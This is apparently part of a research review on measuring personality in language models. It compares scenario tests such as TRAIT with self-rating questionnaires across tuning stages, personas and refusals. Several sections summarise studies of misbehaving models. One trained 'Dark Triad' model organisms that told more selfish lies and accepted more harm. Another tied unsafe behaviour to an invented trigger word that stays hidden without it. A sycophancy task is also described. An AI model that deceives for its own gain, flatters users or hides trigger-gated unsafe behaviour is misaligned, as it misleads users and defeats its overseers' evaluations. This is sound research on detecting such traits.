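Alignment tuning usually has two stages. The model first learns from example answers (instruction-tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, SFT), then from judgments about which of two answers is better (preference-tuning). A common preference-tuning method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lee and colleagues followed Llama-2-7B through both stages, to Tulu2-7B-SFT and then Tulu2-7B-DPO, and concluded that instruction-tuning causes nearly all of the change in trait scores.

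The paper reports changes from only the first of its three prompts, as a comparison with the detailed scores shows. Under that prompt, the psychopathy score falls by 49.8 points in the first stage. It falls by 35.4 points averaged over all three prompts, and by 24.0 under the bare prompt. The paper reports an average drop of 81% in the Dark Triad, but the drop is about 72% when all three prompts are included.

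The appendix also has scores for another sequence, which the paper doesn't analyse in this way. Mistral-7B was instruction-tuned to make Mistral-7B-SFT, which was then preference-tuned to make Zephyr-7B. The table gives the change at each stage for both sequences.

| Trait | Llama 2 to Tulu2-SFT, first prompt | Llama 2 to Tulu2-SFT, all prompts | Tulu2-SFT to Tulu2-DPO, all prompts | Mistral to Mistral-SFT, all prompts | Mistral-SFT to Zephyr, all prompts |
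|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −8.2 | −6.0 | −1.3 | −6.0 | −8.4 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | +10.2 | +0.1 | +6.0 | −1.1 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | −19.8 | −0.3 | −6.0 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +22.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −6.5 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | −13.7 | +1.8 | +4.9 | +16.9 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −35.4 | −2.8 | −10.1 | +6.7 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | −27.8 | −1.2 | −8.4 | +3.0 |
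| Narcissism | −37.7 | −32.3 | −1.2 | −5.7 | +0.5 |

The conclusion that preference-tuning has little effect on personality holds for Llama 2 with any prompt. Instruction-tuning moves the average trait by 21 points and preference-tuning by about 1. For Mistral, instruction-tuning and preference-tuning have about the same effect (5.9 and 5.4 points). Preference-tuning raised the neuroticism of Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral, by 17 points, and the rise appears under all three prompts (11.9, 17.7 and 21.2). The conclusion is therefore a finding about Tulu2, the tuned version of Llama 2, and the Zephyr results in the same paper contradict it.

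Neuroticism scores also depend on who tunes the model. Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B scores 5 points higher than the base model, while Tulu2-SFT, tuned from the same base, scores 14 points lower.

### The link to training data

Lee and colleagues suggest that the content of the tuning data determines which traits move. They ran their TRAIT-trained classifier over Tulu2Mix, the example answers behind Tulu2-SFT, and over UltraFeedback, the preference pairs behind Tulu2-DPO. For each trait they calculated

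balance = % of texts labelled high − % of texts labelled low.

For preference pairs, the score is the balance among the chosen answers minus the balance among the rejected ones. In Tulu2Mix, the sign of the balance matched the direction of the model's change for seven of the eight traits. In UltraFeedback, every balance was within 0.005 of zero, which fits the small changes that followed.

The direction of the imbalance in the training data predicts changes in trait scores better than its size does. The balance for openness is −31.1, more than ten times as large as any other, yet openness changed less than any other trait. Machiavellianism fell by 35 points after training on data with a balance of −0.01. Narcissism was the only trait that moved in the opposite direction to its balance, falling by 38 points although the balance was slightly positive. The classifier may label a lot of neutral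 text, such as code or plain instructions, as low openness. It identifies the right trait for only about 64% of questionnaire statements, and the models' training examples are even less like the text the classifier was trained on.

Across several families, the paper reports a correlation of .79 between the average change in a trait and its average balance, leaving out openness as an outlier. With openness included, the same published figures give .19. Without it, but with the changes recalculated for the four named families, the correlation is .66, which is not significant because seven traits require about .75. Data composition plausibly matters, but the evidence for it here is correlational and depends on which numbers are used. Training the same base model on two datasets that differ only in their balance would be a much better test.

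### Self-ratings before and after tuning

Among the questionnaire studies, *The Personality Illusion* has the largest set of matched pairs. It covers six base models (two from Meta's Llama family, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo2) and the tuned version of each. All twelve models took the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which measures self-control and goal-directed behaviour. Each model answered every statement 27 times, three times for each combination of three general system prompts and three settings of output randomness.

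To look for changes in trait levels, the researchers used logistic regression to predict from the six trait scores whether a set of answers came from a base or a tuned model. Higher openness predicted a tuned model (coefficient 1.48), as did higher agreeableness (0.74), while higher neuroticism predicted a base model (−1.20). Extraversion and conscientiousness were not significant predictors. The openness coefficient means that, with the other scores held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in openness multiplies the odds that the model is tuned by about 4.4. The paper also describes tuned models as about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and one lower in neuroticism. These figures look like rounded coefficients, but a logistic coefficient does not measure the difference between two averages.

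Answers from tuned models also varied significantly less on all the traits but agreeableness, five of the six. The size of the drop is unclear because the paper's introduction gives 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60–66% across traits, measured as the median distance from the median. The researchers interpret the drop as greater stability. If the spread also includes differences between models, part of the drop could mean that the six tuned models have become more alike, and so harder to rank.

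Finally, the traits became more closely related in tuned models. Self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism, all at p < .001. In base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were significantly related to self-regulation. *The Personality Illusion* treats this as a more consolidated, human-like profile. Socially desirable responding would produce the same pattern, because it would raise reports of self-control, kindness and calm together.

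Self-ratings do register large effects of tuning, so the claim that they miss them is too strong. Tuning raises self-rated openness but lowers openness in TRAIT in three of four families. It lowers self-rated neuroticism but raises neuroticism in TRAIT in three of four. Both studies tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, though with different tuned versions of Mistral, and these two show the largest rises in neuroticism and the largest falls in openness among TRAIT's four families. Agreeableness is the only trait that rises with tuning in both self-ratings and TRAIT.

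This comparison is indirect because the tests come from different teams, which used different prompts. The self-rating results are also averaged over six pairs, so an individual pair could have moved differently from the average. *The Personality Illusion* gave behavioural tasks only to tuned models, because those models had more stable questionnaire profiles, so it did not measure how behaviour changed with tuning.

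### The one pair that took both tests

The direct comparison between TRAIT and its source questionnaires covers six models, including Mistral-7B and its tuned version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Subtracting the base model's scores from the tuned model's gives the difference in their responses.

| Trait | Change on TRAIT | Change on the questionnaire | Difference in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −21 | −4 | −17 |
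| Conscientiousness | +2 | +11 | −9 |
| Extraversion | −10 | −13 | +3 |
| Agreeableness | −1 | +4 | −5 |
| Neuroticism | +17 | −1 | +18 |
| Psychopathy | −5 | −30 | +25 |
| Machiavellianism | −8 | −23 | +15 |
| Narcissism | −6 | −11 | +5 |

Openness and neuroticism scores change by around 20 points on TRAIT's scenarios but hardly at all on the questionnaire. On the Dark Triad, the questionnaire scores change more. Psychopathy falls by 30 points and Machiavellianism by 23 on the questionnaire, compared with 5 and 8 on TRAIT. Averaged over all eight traits, the questionnaire scores change by 12 points and the TRAIT scores by 9.

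Dark Triad scores changed little on TRAIT because they had little room to fall. The base model scored only 12 on psychopathy. The large changes on the questionnaire may come partly from the base model's tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Seven of its eight questionnaire scores were above 50 and the other was 49. Llama-2-7B-chat's scores suggest the same tendency. If tuning removed this tendency, Dark Triad scores would fall without any change in the model's attitude toward manipulation.

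One pair is enough to show that neither format is more sensitive on every trait, but not to settle whether scenarios are more sensitive in general.

### How refusals can hide a change

Tuned models may also refuse to rate themselves. Lee and colleagues report refusal rates by prompt for eight tuned models, including both versions of Tulu2. The instruction-tuned version refused 100%, 55% and 11% of the Big Five Inventory under the three prompts. After preference-tuning, the rates were 100%, 98% and 96%. Preference-tuning moved the model's TRAIT scores by about one point, so it left Tulu2's advice almost unchanged while making the model refuse nearly every request to describe itself. Trait scores leave out this effect of tuning.

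The trait score depends on how researchers handle missing answers. Suppose a base model rates a set of narcissism statements at 3 on average, for a score of 50. Its tuned version would average 1.5 if it answered every statement, for a score of 12.5, but it refuses 80% of them. If the researchers record each refusal as the neutral 3, the tuned version's average is .2 × 1.5 + .8 × 3 = 2.7 and its score is 42.5, so the measured drop is 7.5 points instead of 37.5.

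Researchers can instead drop the refused statements, but then the tuned model's score comes from about two of the nine statements, while the base model's comes from all of them. The dropped answers may also be the most informative. In the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses a statement in favour of manipulation, saying it won't promote dishonesty, and Tulu2-7B-DPO says that, as an AI, it can't be mean to others. The first refusal is close to a low rating for Machiavellianism, so leaving it out pushes the score up.

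A third way is to ignore refusals and record the rating to which the model gives the highest probability. This avoids missing data, but the score no longer describes what a user would see. The questionnaire scores in the direct comparison seem to have been produced this way. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was allowed to refuse, it refused 86%, 66% and 21% of the Big Five Inventory, and between 26% and 81% of the Short Dark Triad. The drops in its questionnaire scores therefore partly compare the base model's ratings with ratings the tuned model would usually have declined to give.

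TRAIT mostly avoids this problem, with a refusal rate of about 3% in free answers. That is an advantage for studying tuning, whichever format proves more sensitive.

### Training a trait in through the questionnaire

Alignment tuning changes many things at once and rarely targets a personality trait. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed models' traits by training them on questionnaire answers, then checked whether their behaviour on other tests changed. They started from seven already tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the results are about further training rather than the step from base to tuned model. A model organism here is a model that researchers have purposely given a harmful tendency in order to study it.

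Each training example paired a questionnaire statement with the most extreme answer for the trait, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". There were only 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. For OpenAI's models, the researchers had to leave out 20 of the psychopathy statements because they broke the company's usage policies. The researchers reworded some statements so that half the answers agreed and half disagreed. They trained one version of each model on all three sets together, and a matching "light" series on the opposite answers.

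The new models then took the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training sets, and an empathy questionnaire. They also answered 20 moral dilemmas and six deception scenarios. In the ten congruent dilemmas, the harmful act is wrong both by moral rules and by its consequences. In the ten incongruent ones, causing harm brings about a better outcome. In three of the deception scenarios, a lie benefits the model at the other party's expense, and in the other three, honesty benefits the other party. The table shows averages over the seven models, with ratings on the 1–5 scale.

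| Extra training | Rated Machiavellianism | Rated narcissism | Rated psychopathy | Accepts harm, congruent | Accepts harm, incongruent | Tells the selfish lie | Tells the helpful truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22% | 50% | 34% | 80% |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54% | 71% | 48% | 74% |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40% | 68% | 54% | 60% |
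| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50% | 71% | 51% | 67% |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 44% | 72% | 48% | 77% |

Self-ratings, empathy ratings and scenario answers all moved in the antisocial direction. A few dozen ratings were enough to change how models answered moral dilemmas, so the two formats are connected inside these models. This connection counts against one reading of the earlier studies, that self-ratings are unrelated to how models behave.

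How far the scenario answers moved is harder to judge. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models had learned the short answer format of their training data too well and were worse at following instructions in general. A model that follows questions less well will answer more at random, which moves its yes/no answers towards 50%. The rates of accepting harm in the congruent dilemmas, telling selfish lies and telling helpful truths all moved towards 50%, from above or below. Only the rate of accepting harm in the incongruent dilemmas moved away from 50%, by 18 to 22 points, and a model may also accept harm there because it weighs up consequences. Random answering can't explain the self-ratings, because random ratings would average 3 and all the trained versions rated themselves above that on every trait.

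The training was also less specific than its labels suggest. All four versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, including the narcissistic and psychopathic ones, and the Machiavellian version rated itself more psychopathic than the psychopathic version did. The higher a version's average Dark Triad rating, the fewer selfish lies it told. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so this pattern may mean nothing, but it also doesn't suggest that the ratings can identify which version lies most.

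Lulla and colleagues point out that the narcissistic models lied most, and that lying also predicted narcissism among the 277 people who completed every task in their first study. The human result is weak because the statistical model behind it had a cross-validated R² of −.09, so it predicted new people's narcissism worse than guessing the average would.

### Other studies of trained models

Three papers from the autumn of 2026 come close to the missing design. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained models towards either Feeling or Thinking, as the Myers-Briggs defines them, and gave the trained versions both a questionnaire and situational tasks. It uses the questionnaire to confirm that the training worked. Training towards Feeling raised the share of Feeling answers in all four models, by 9 to 20 points, and training towards Thinking lowered it by 4 to 24. The percentages are all multiples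 of 1/46, so the smallest shift is probably a change in two answers out of 46. Unlike alignment tuning, which changes traits as a side effect, this training deliberately targeted a personality preference.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tracked models through alignment tuning by comparing base, SFT, DPO and final versions in three training sequences. It measured how a description of the respondent changes a model's answers, but did not compare the model's own trait scores on scenario tests and questionnaires.

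*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used only TRAIT, on a model whose training had tied unsafe behaviour to an invented word. With the word in the system prompt, all three Dark Triad scores rose from low values to near the top of the scale. Conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness changed little. TRAIT can therefore detect a large trained-in change, and the low Dark Triad scores of ordinary tuned models are not caused by a limit in its items. Without the word, the same model scored low on every Dark Triad trait, so a researcher running the scenarios in the usual way would have missed the change.

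## Scores when a model is told to adopt a personality

A prompt can move trait scores as far as training can. If the text before a test includes a sentence such as "You are an assistant with high extraversion", most tuned models give more extraverted answers. Researchers call the assigned character a persona. The earlier comparisons had too few models, but one model can take a test under hundreds of personas, each counted as a separate respondent. However, a correlation across personas mostly reflects whether the same instruction changes scores on both tests, while a correlation across models concerns the tendencies that models have without such an instruction.

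### Why assigned personalities raise correlations

Two tests correlate more strongly when respondents differ more, and personas can make respondents differ a great deal. In the earlier invented example, two tests with a random error of 3 points correlated at about .31 when the models were nearly alike. If personas gave half the respondents a true score of 10 and the other half 90, the standard deviation of true scores would be 40 and, with the same error, the correlation would be 1600 / (1600 + 9), or .99.

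Personas can even produce a high correlation between tests that have nothing else in common. Suppose that a questionnaire and a scenario test both have scores averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the two sets of scores are unrelated. An instruction then adds 40 points to both scores for half the respondents and subtracts 40 from both for the rest. The instruction contributes a variance of 40² = 1600 that the tests share, and each test keeps its own variance of 10² = 100, so

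r = 1600 / (1600 + 100) = .94.

The correlation without the instruction was zero, so the .94 comes entirely from the instruction.

Scores on the TRAIT scenarios show a similar effect between traits. Lee and colleagues compared correlations among four traits in models assigned personalities to published correlations in people.

| Pair of traits | People | Models with assigned personalities |
|---|---|---|
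| Machiavellianism and narcissism | .25 | .97 |
| Narcissism and psychopathy | .50 | .95 |
| Machiavellianism and psychopathy | .31 | .90 |
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −.47 | −.86 |
| Agreeableness and narcissism | −.36 | −.76 |
| Agreeableness and psychopathy | −.24 | −.65 |

All the correlations have the same sign as in people but are much stronger, and Lee and colleagues suspect the explicit instructions are the reason. Taken at face value, the .97 correlation between Machiavellianism and narcissism would mean that they are practically one trait.

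### Agreement between two questionnaires

The best-known evidence that personality scores from language models are valid comes from models told to adopt personas. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-statement IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory. The figures here are from that preprint. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

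The researchers used 50 short self-descriptions from a dialogue dataset as personas. These included lines such as "I like to remodel homes" and did not mention traits. The researchers combined each persona with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, and treated each of the 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) as a respondent who took both questionnaires. For each model, they correlated the two questionnaires' scores for each trait across the 1,250 respondents, then averaged the correlations for the five traits.

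The table gives results for some of the models. The last column shows how much higher these correlations were, on average, than correlations between different traits, ignoring minus signs. The researchers wanted this difference to be at least .40.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Advantage over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
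| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
| Six base models | −.01 to .05 | −.24 to .01 |

GPT-4o's correlation of .90 means that personas that scored higher on one questionnaire also tended to score higher on the other. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than Llama 2-Chat, because each correlation was calculated within one model. The base models' correlations are close to zero, so their scores on the two questionnaires barely agreed.

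These personas should inflate the correlations less than "high" and "low" instructions do, because they don't assign trait levels. Two other influences may still raise the correlations. Both questionnaires used the same introductions and answer scales, so a layout that makes a model agree more readily would shift both scores, although reverse-worded statements cancel part of this effect. Scores for different traits also seem to share a common influence. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they correlated at about .56 on average (.84 − .28), ignoring sign, so part of its .84 correlation may reflect a general tendency, such as how favourably a persona describes itself.

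Two questionnaires that both ask for ratings of statements can agree closely with each other without agreeing with scenario tests. Song and colleagues found that two Big Five questionnaires agreed far better with each other than with the models' likely replies to users. Serapio-García and colleagues also correlated the IPIP-NEO with 11 other psychological tests, including measures of aggression, mood and creativity. For the larger tuned models, the results mostly resembled those in people. But these tests also used statements with rating scales, so the results show consistency across many self-reports. Serapio-García, quoted in St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, says the method can test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. Such a test requires a measure of behaviour as well as the questionnaires.

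The researchers then assigned trait levels directly. They combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, with words such as "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait. In 11 of 12 tuned models, the Spearman correlation between the assigned level and the IPIP-NEO score averaged at least .80 across the five traits. Four of the models also wrote social media posts under the same kind of persona, and the researchers rated the effect on the posts as excellent for all four. Personas therefore change writing as well as ratings, but a post is a likely place for an assigned personality to appear, since a model told that it is extremely talkative can simply write in a talkative style.

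### Assigned traits in TRAIT's scenarios

Lee and colleagues compared the two formats by assigning eight tuned models personas with a high or low level of each trait. They recorded the share of cases in which the score moved as instructed, which they call internal validity. The percentages are consistent with one case per model and trait, which would be 40 cases for the Big Five and 24 for the Dark Triad. The counts in the table assume this.

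| Test | Big Five | Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 45.0% (18 of 40) | |
| IPIP-NEO | 40.0% (16 of 40) | |
| Short Dark Triad | | 33.3% (8 of 24) |
| Anthropic-Eval (yes/no) | 62.5% (25 of 40) | 41.6% (10 of 24) |
| TRAIT | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 83.3% (20 of 24) |

TRAIT's scores followed the instructions much more often than the questionnaires' scores did. The paper doesn't fully define success, so it is unclear how good the Big Five Inventory's 45% success rate is. If the score under the "high" instruction only has to exceed the score under the "low" one, the success rate expected by chance is 50%, and the inventory did no better than that. If the score without an instruction must also lie between the two, the rate expected by chance is one in six.

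Lee and colleagues' low questionnaire figures seem to conflict with Serapio-García and colleagues' finding that IPIP-NEO scores followed assigned levels closely. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Lee and colleagues gave models a trait's name and description, while Serapio-García and colleagues used lists of graded adjectives. Seven of Lee and colleagues' eight models were small and open, and some refused to rate most questionnaire statements or changed most of their ratings when the researchers reversed the answer scale. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible ratings, so a model could not refuse. TRAIT's advantage may therefore be limited to small models given simple instructions, rather than reflecting a general weakness of self-ratings.

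Lee and colleagues published detailed scores for four models, but only on TRAIT. Each cell in the next table shows the scores under the "low" persona, with no persona, and under the "high" persona, each averaged over three prompt templates.

| Trait | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1 / 58 / 94 | 27 / 63 / 94 | 7 / 49 / 78 | 54 / 60 / 89 |
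| Conscientiousness | 6 / 93 / 99 | 31 / 93 / 98 | 34 / 88 / 95 | 47 / 82 / 81 |
| Extraversion | 3 / 35 / 96 | 14 / 38 / 92 | 3 / 32 / 77 | 33 / 47 / 87 |
| Agreeableness | 0 / 86 / 98 | 7 / 72 / 89 | 11 / 72 / 87 | 35 / 76 / 84 |
| Neuroticism | 3 / 24 / 86 | 31 / 36 / 85 | 15 / 36 / 62 | 11 / 39 / 59 |
| Psychopathy | 0 / 0 / 72 | 12 / 10 / 99 | 2 / 7 / 76 | 22 / 21 / 72 |
| Machiavellianism | 3 / 11 / 99 | 9 / 22 / 97 | 7 / 16 / 76 | 29 / 30 / 77 |
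| Narcissism | 2 / 8 / 99 | 5 / 16 / 96 | 3 / 13 / 72 | 20 / 19 / 75 |

The gap between a model's scores under the "low" and "high" personas largely measures how well it follows instructions. GPT-4 moves from almost 0 to almost 100 on most traits, while Llama-2-7B-chat moves much less. The larger Llama-2-13B-chat follows the personas better on average, scoring 83.0 under "high" personas and 23.7 under "low" ones, compared with 77.9 and 31.3 for the 7B model. On the Dark Triad, Llama-2-7B-chat scores about the same under the "low" persona as with no persona.

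A persona can also reverse the ranking of models. GPT-4 scores lowest of the four models on both Machiavellianism and narcissism without a persona, but highest on both under the "high" persona. The "high" scores would therefore mislead a researcher who wanted to know which model gives the most manipulative advice by default.

The averages also hide large differences between templates. Under the "high" persona, GPT-4's psychopathy score was 37.3, 80.0 or 99.7 depending on the template. GPT-3.5's conscientiousness score under the "low" persona was 5.7, 24.7 or 63.4. Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting has limited success in producing high psychopathy, and conjecture that alignment tuning inhibits it. That holds for GPT-4 with one template but not with another, and GPT-3.5 scored above 97 on psychopathy with all three. How far a model adopts a persona seems to depend as much on the wording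 of the prompt as on the trait.

### Personas in behavioural tasks

Personas are easy to follow in a TRAIT scenario because each option clearly fits a high or a low level of the trait. A model told to be agreeable only has to find the agreeable option. *The Personality Illusion* used tasks whose options don't clearly match a high or a low level of a trait.

The researchers tested 12 tuned models with two personas, which they wrote in three ways following earlier studies. With the agreeableness persona, the models took a sycophancy task, in which the model answers a moral dilemma and then sees it again, preceded by a user's opposing opinion. The score depends on whether the model switches to the user's side. With the self-regulation persona, they took the Columbia Card Task, in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, earning points for good cards and losing points for bad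 ones. The researchers chose these pairings because agreeable people tend to conform more and people with good self-control tend to take fewer risks.

The researchers then used logistic regression, as they had for base and tuned models, to predict from the scores whether the model had been given a persona. The table shows the range of coefficients across the three ways of writing each persona.

| Persona | Self-rating of the assigned trait | Behaviour in the task |
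|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

A coefficient of 3.6 means that each standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 37. The largest sycophancy coefficient multiplies them by only 1.4, but it was statistically significant, so the persona did affect sycophancy under at least one wording. None of the risk-taking coefficients was significant. The coefficients measure how well a score predicts whether the persona was present, not how many points the persona adds to the score. The two columns also come from different regressions, since the self-rating ones include all six trait scores and the behavioural ones include a single task score.

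Even the self-ratings did not change quite as intended. The self-regulation persona had a larger coefficient for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation, and negative coefficients for agreeableness and openness. In the researchers' earlier comparison, which used no personas, tuned models with higher self-regulation also rated themselves higher on agreeableness and openness.

*The Personality Illusion* interprets the results as a split between how models describe themselves and how they act. Some of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. A broad trait is only one of many influences on a single decision, so even a perfectly played agreeable character might change its mind about a moral dilemma only slightly more often. An agreeable character could also keep its first answer because it cares about the people in the dilemma. The experiment is good evidence that a persona's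 effect on self-ratings doesn't necessarily carry over to a task. It is weaker evidence about scenario tests, where personas had very large effects.

### Situations that reward a good or bad impression

A prompt can also give a model a reason to present itself in a certain way without naming a trait. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* adapts a method from human testing, where job applicants may exaggerate their virtues and defendants may exaggerate their problems. The researchers gave TRAIT's Dark Triad scenarios, about 1,000 per trait, to seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5. In the neutral condition, the models were told that their answers were private and would not be judged. Four other prompts described an assessment with something at stake but did not say which answers would help. Two more stated what impression to give.

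| Situation in the prompt | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Good impression, job at a psychological treatment centre | Fell in most models | Fell in all seven, sometimes from near zero |
| Good impression, court review before return to society | Smaller falls, with a few slight rises | Mostly small falls, but rises in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
| Bad impression, leadership job that involves harming employees' interests | Rose in most models | Mixed |
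| Bad impression, court assessment that could lead to treatment instead of punishment | Mixed | Mixed |
| Explicit instruction to appear ruthless for the leadership job | Rose by more than 70 points in most models | Large rises in several models, but more variation |
| Explicit instruction to appear mentally impaired for the court | Smaller but still substantial rises | Smaller but still substantial rises |

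Without any pressure, Machiavellianism had the highest median score of the three traits and psychopathy the lowest. Most models scored close to zero on psychopathy, so their scores had little room to fall. Mistral Large 3, which started relatively high, dropped substantially in both good-impression situations.

The researchers tested each change by counting the scenarios in which a model's choice switched. Besides a significance test, they calculated an index of direction, which simplifies to

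Q = (switches to high − switches to low) / (all switches + 1).

If 60 of 1,000 choices switch from low to high and 20 switch the other way, Q is 40 / 81, or .49, and the score rises by 4 points. If 10 choices switch to high and none switch to low, Q is .91, but the score rises by only 1 point. A large Q means that nearly all the switches went the same way, even if few choices switched.

The models could give high Dark Triad answers when explicitly instructed to, so inability does not explain their modest response to the implicit bad-impression prompts. The researchers suggest that the prompts were ambiguous, since a model could take a harsh setting as a cue to behave especially well, and that alignment tuning may discourage harmful answers. Their explanation for the difference between the job and the court is that job applications offer a clearer and more familiar reason to manage impressions.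 A simpler explanation may be that "ruthless" is close to a description of the Dark Triad, whereas someone pretending to be severely impaired has no particular reason to recommend manipulation or boasting.

Most models left out fewer than 3% of answers, but under explicit instructions, 37.4% to 61.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered, mostly in the court situation. Its valid answers showed some of the largest score increases of any model, but they cover only part of the test, and the scenarios it refused may be the most harmful ones.

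The study has no questionnaire scores to compare with these. Its "self-assessment" condition uses the neutral prompt and the same TRAIT scenarios, whereas in other studies the term means self-ratings. The paper cites Salecha and colleagues (2024) for evidence that models shift towards socially desirable answers on Big Five questionnaires. Both formats can therefore be distorted, but finding out which is easier to distort would require testing the same models under the same pressure in both.

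### Assigned and default character

When two tests agree under personas, both are responding to the same trait description, and the model can apply that description in both formats. This is a useful check, because a questionnaire whose scores don't change when a capable model receives a clear instruction probably won't detect subtler differences either. But the agreement is very weak evidence about a model's default character. GPT-4 can play a narcissist better than the other three models and still give the least narcissistic advice when it has no persona. A strong correlation across personas is compatible with any correlation, including zero, across the same models' default scores.

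Researchers could still use personas to test whether the two formats agree by looking at the differences that the instruction does not explain. They could give several models both formats under the same personas, subtract each persona's average score, and correlate what remains. In the invented example above, this would remove the 40-point shifts and return the correlation from .94 to zero. Lee and colleagues assigned traits in both formats, but for the questionnaires they report only how often scores moved as instructed, which is not enough for this calculation.

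A model's default scores also depend on the particular neutral prompt used. GPT-3.5's neuroticism score on TRAIT more than doubled under the bare prompt, and describing a job assessment lowered most models' Machiavellianism scores. Products built on language models often add their own instructions, so measuring a finished chatbot's trait scores requires running both tests with those instructions in place.

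## How much of the disagreement comes from the rating scale

Questionnaires and scenario tests can disagree even when the prompt is neutral. Three explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | A rating scale adds errors of its own, such as a habit of agreeing | Scores change when a model answers the same statements in another format |
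| Different content | A statement about a general tendency and a question about one situation ask for different information | Changing the answer format alone matters little, and statements about a specific behaviour predict it better than broad ones |
| Separation | A model's self-description has little to do with its conduct | Even specific, undistorted self-ratings fail to predict what the model does in a new conversation |

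Most paired studies change the content and the answer format together, so their results can't separate distortion caused by the rating scale from the effect of different content. The table shows the four possible combinations of content and format.

| | The model rates | The model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about itself | Big Five Inventory, Short Dark Triad | Forced-choice questionnaires |
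| Situations | Ratings of possible responses | TRAIT, STAR |

The Big Five Inventory is in the top left of this table and TRAIT is in the bottom right, so comparing them changes two things at once, including the format, while comparing neighbouring cells changes only one. Ai and colleagues used seven-point scales for both of their tests, but they also changed the format, because rating a situation meant picking a point between two opposing actions (graded forced choice).

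### Habits of agreeing and of staying in the middle

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Questionnaires counter it with statements that run against the trait, since a respondent who agrees with everything then gains points on some statements and loses them on others. The protection is complete only if a trait has equal numbers of both kinds. If a model gives every statement a rating worth s on the 0–100 scale, and k of a trait's n statements run with the trait, its score is

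score = [k × s + (n − k) × (100 − s)] / n.

The questionnaire scores that Lee and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B-chat fit this formula almost perfectly. If the model's average rating was 4.33 for every statement, for example because it always answered 5 under one prompt and 4 under the other two, then s is 83.3 and the formula gives the scores in the fourth column.

| Trait | Statements with the trait | Statements against it | Score from identical ratings | Llama-2-7B-chat's score |
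|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8 | 2 | 70 | 70 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 4 | 54 | 54 |
| Extraversion | 5 | 3 | 58 | 58 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 4 | 54 | 54 |
| Neuroticism | 5 | 3 | 58 | 58 |
| Psychopathy | 7 | 2 | 69 | 70 |
| Machiavellianism | 9 | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| Narcissism | 6 | 3 | 61 | 61 |

Llama-2-7B-chat's questionnaire scores seem to contain almost no information about its personality. Its highest score is for Machiavellianism because none of the nine statements for that trait is reverse-scored. Its high neuroticism score also explains some of the poor agreement between TRAIT and the questionnaire on that trait. Without this model, the Pearson correlation for neuroticism rises from .03 to about .26, though neither figure is precise with only five models.

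None of the other five models fits the formula closely, and agreement bias can't explain most of the gaps that remain. Raising every rating by a full point would add only 8 points to a narcissism score, because agreeing with three of the nine statements lowers the score, but the five models score 41 points higher on the questionnaire than on TRAIT. For conscientiousness, where the questionnaire scores are lower than TRAIT's, the same bias would add less than 3 points to the questionnaire score.

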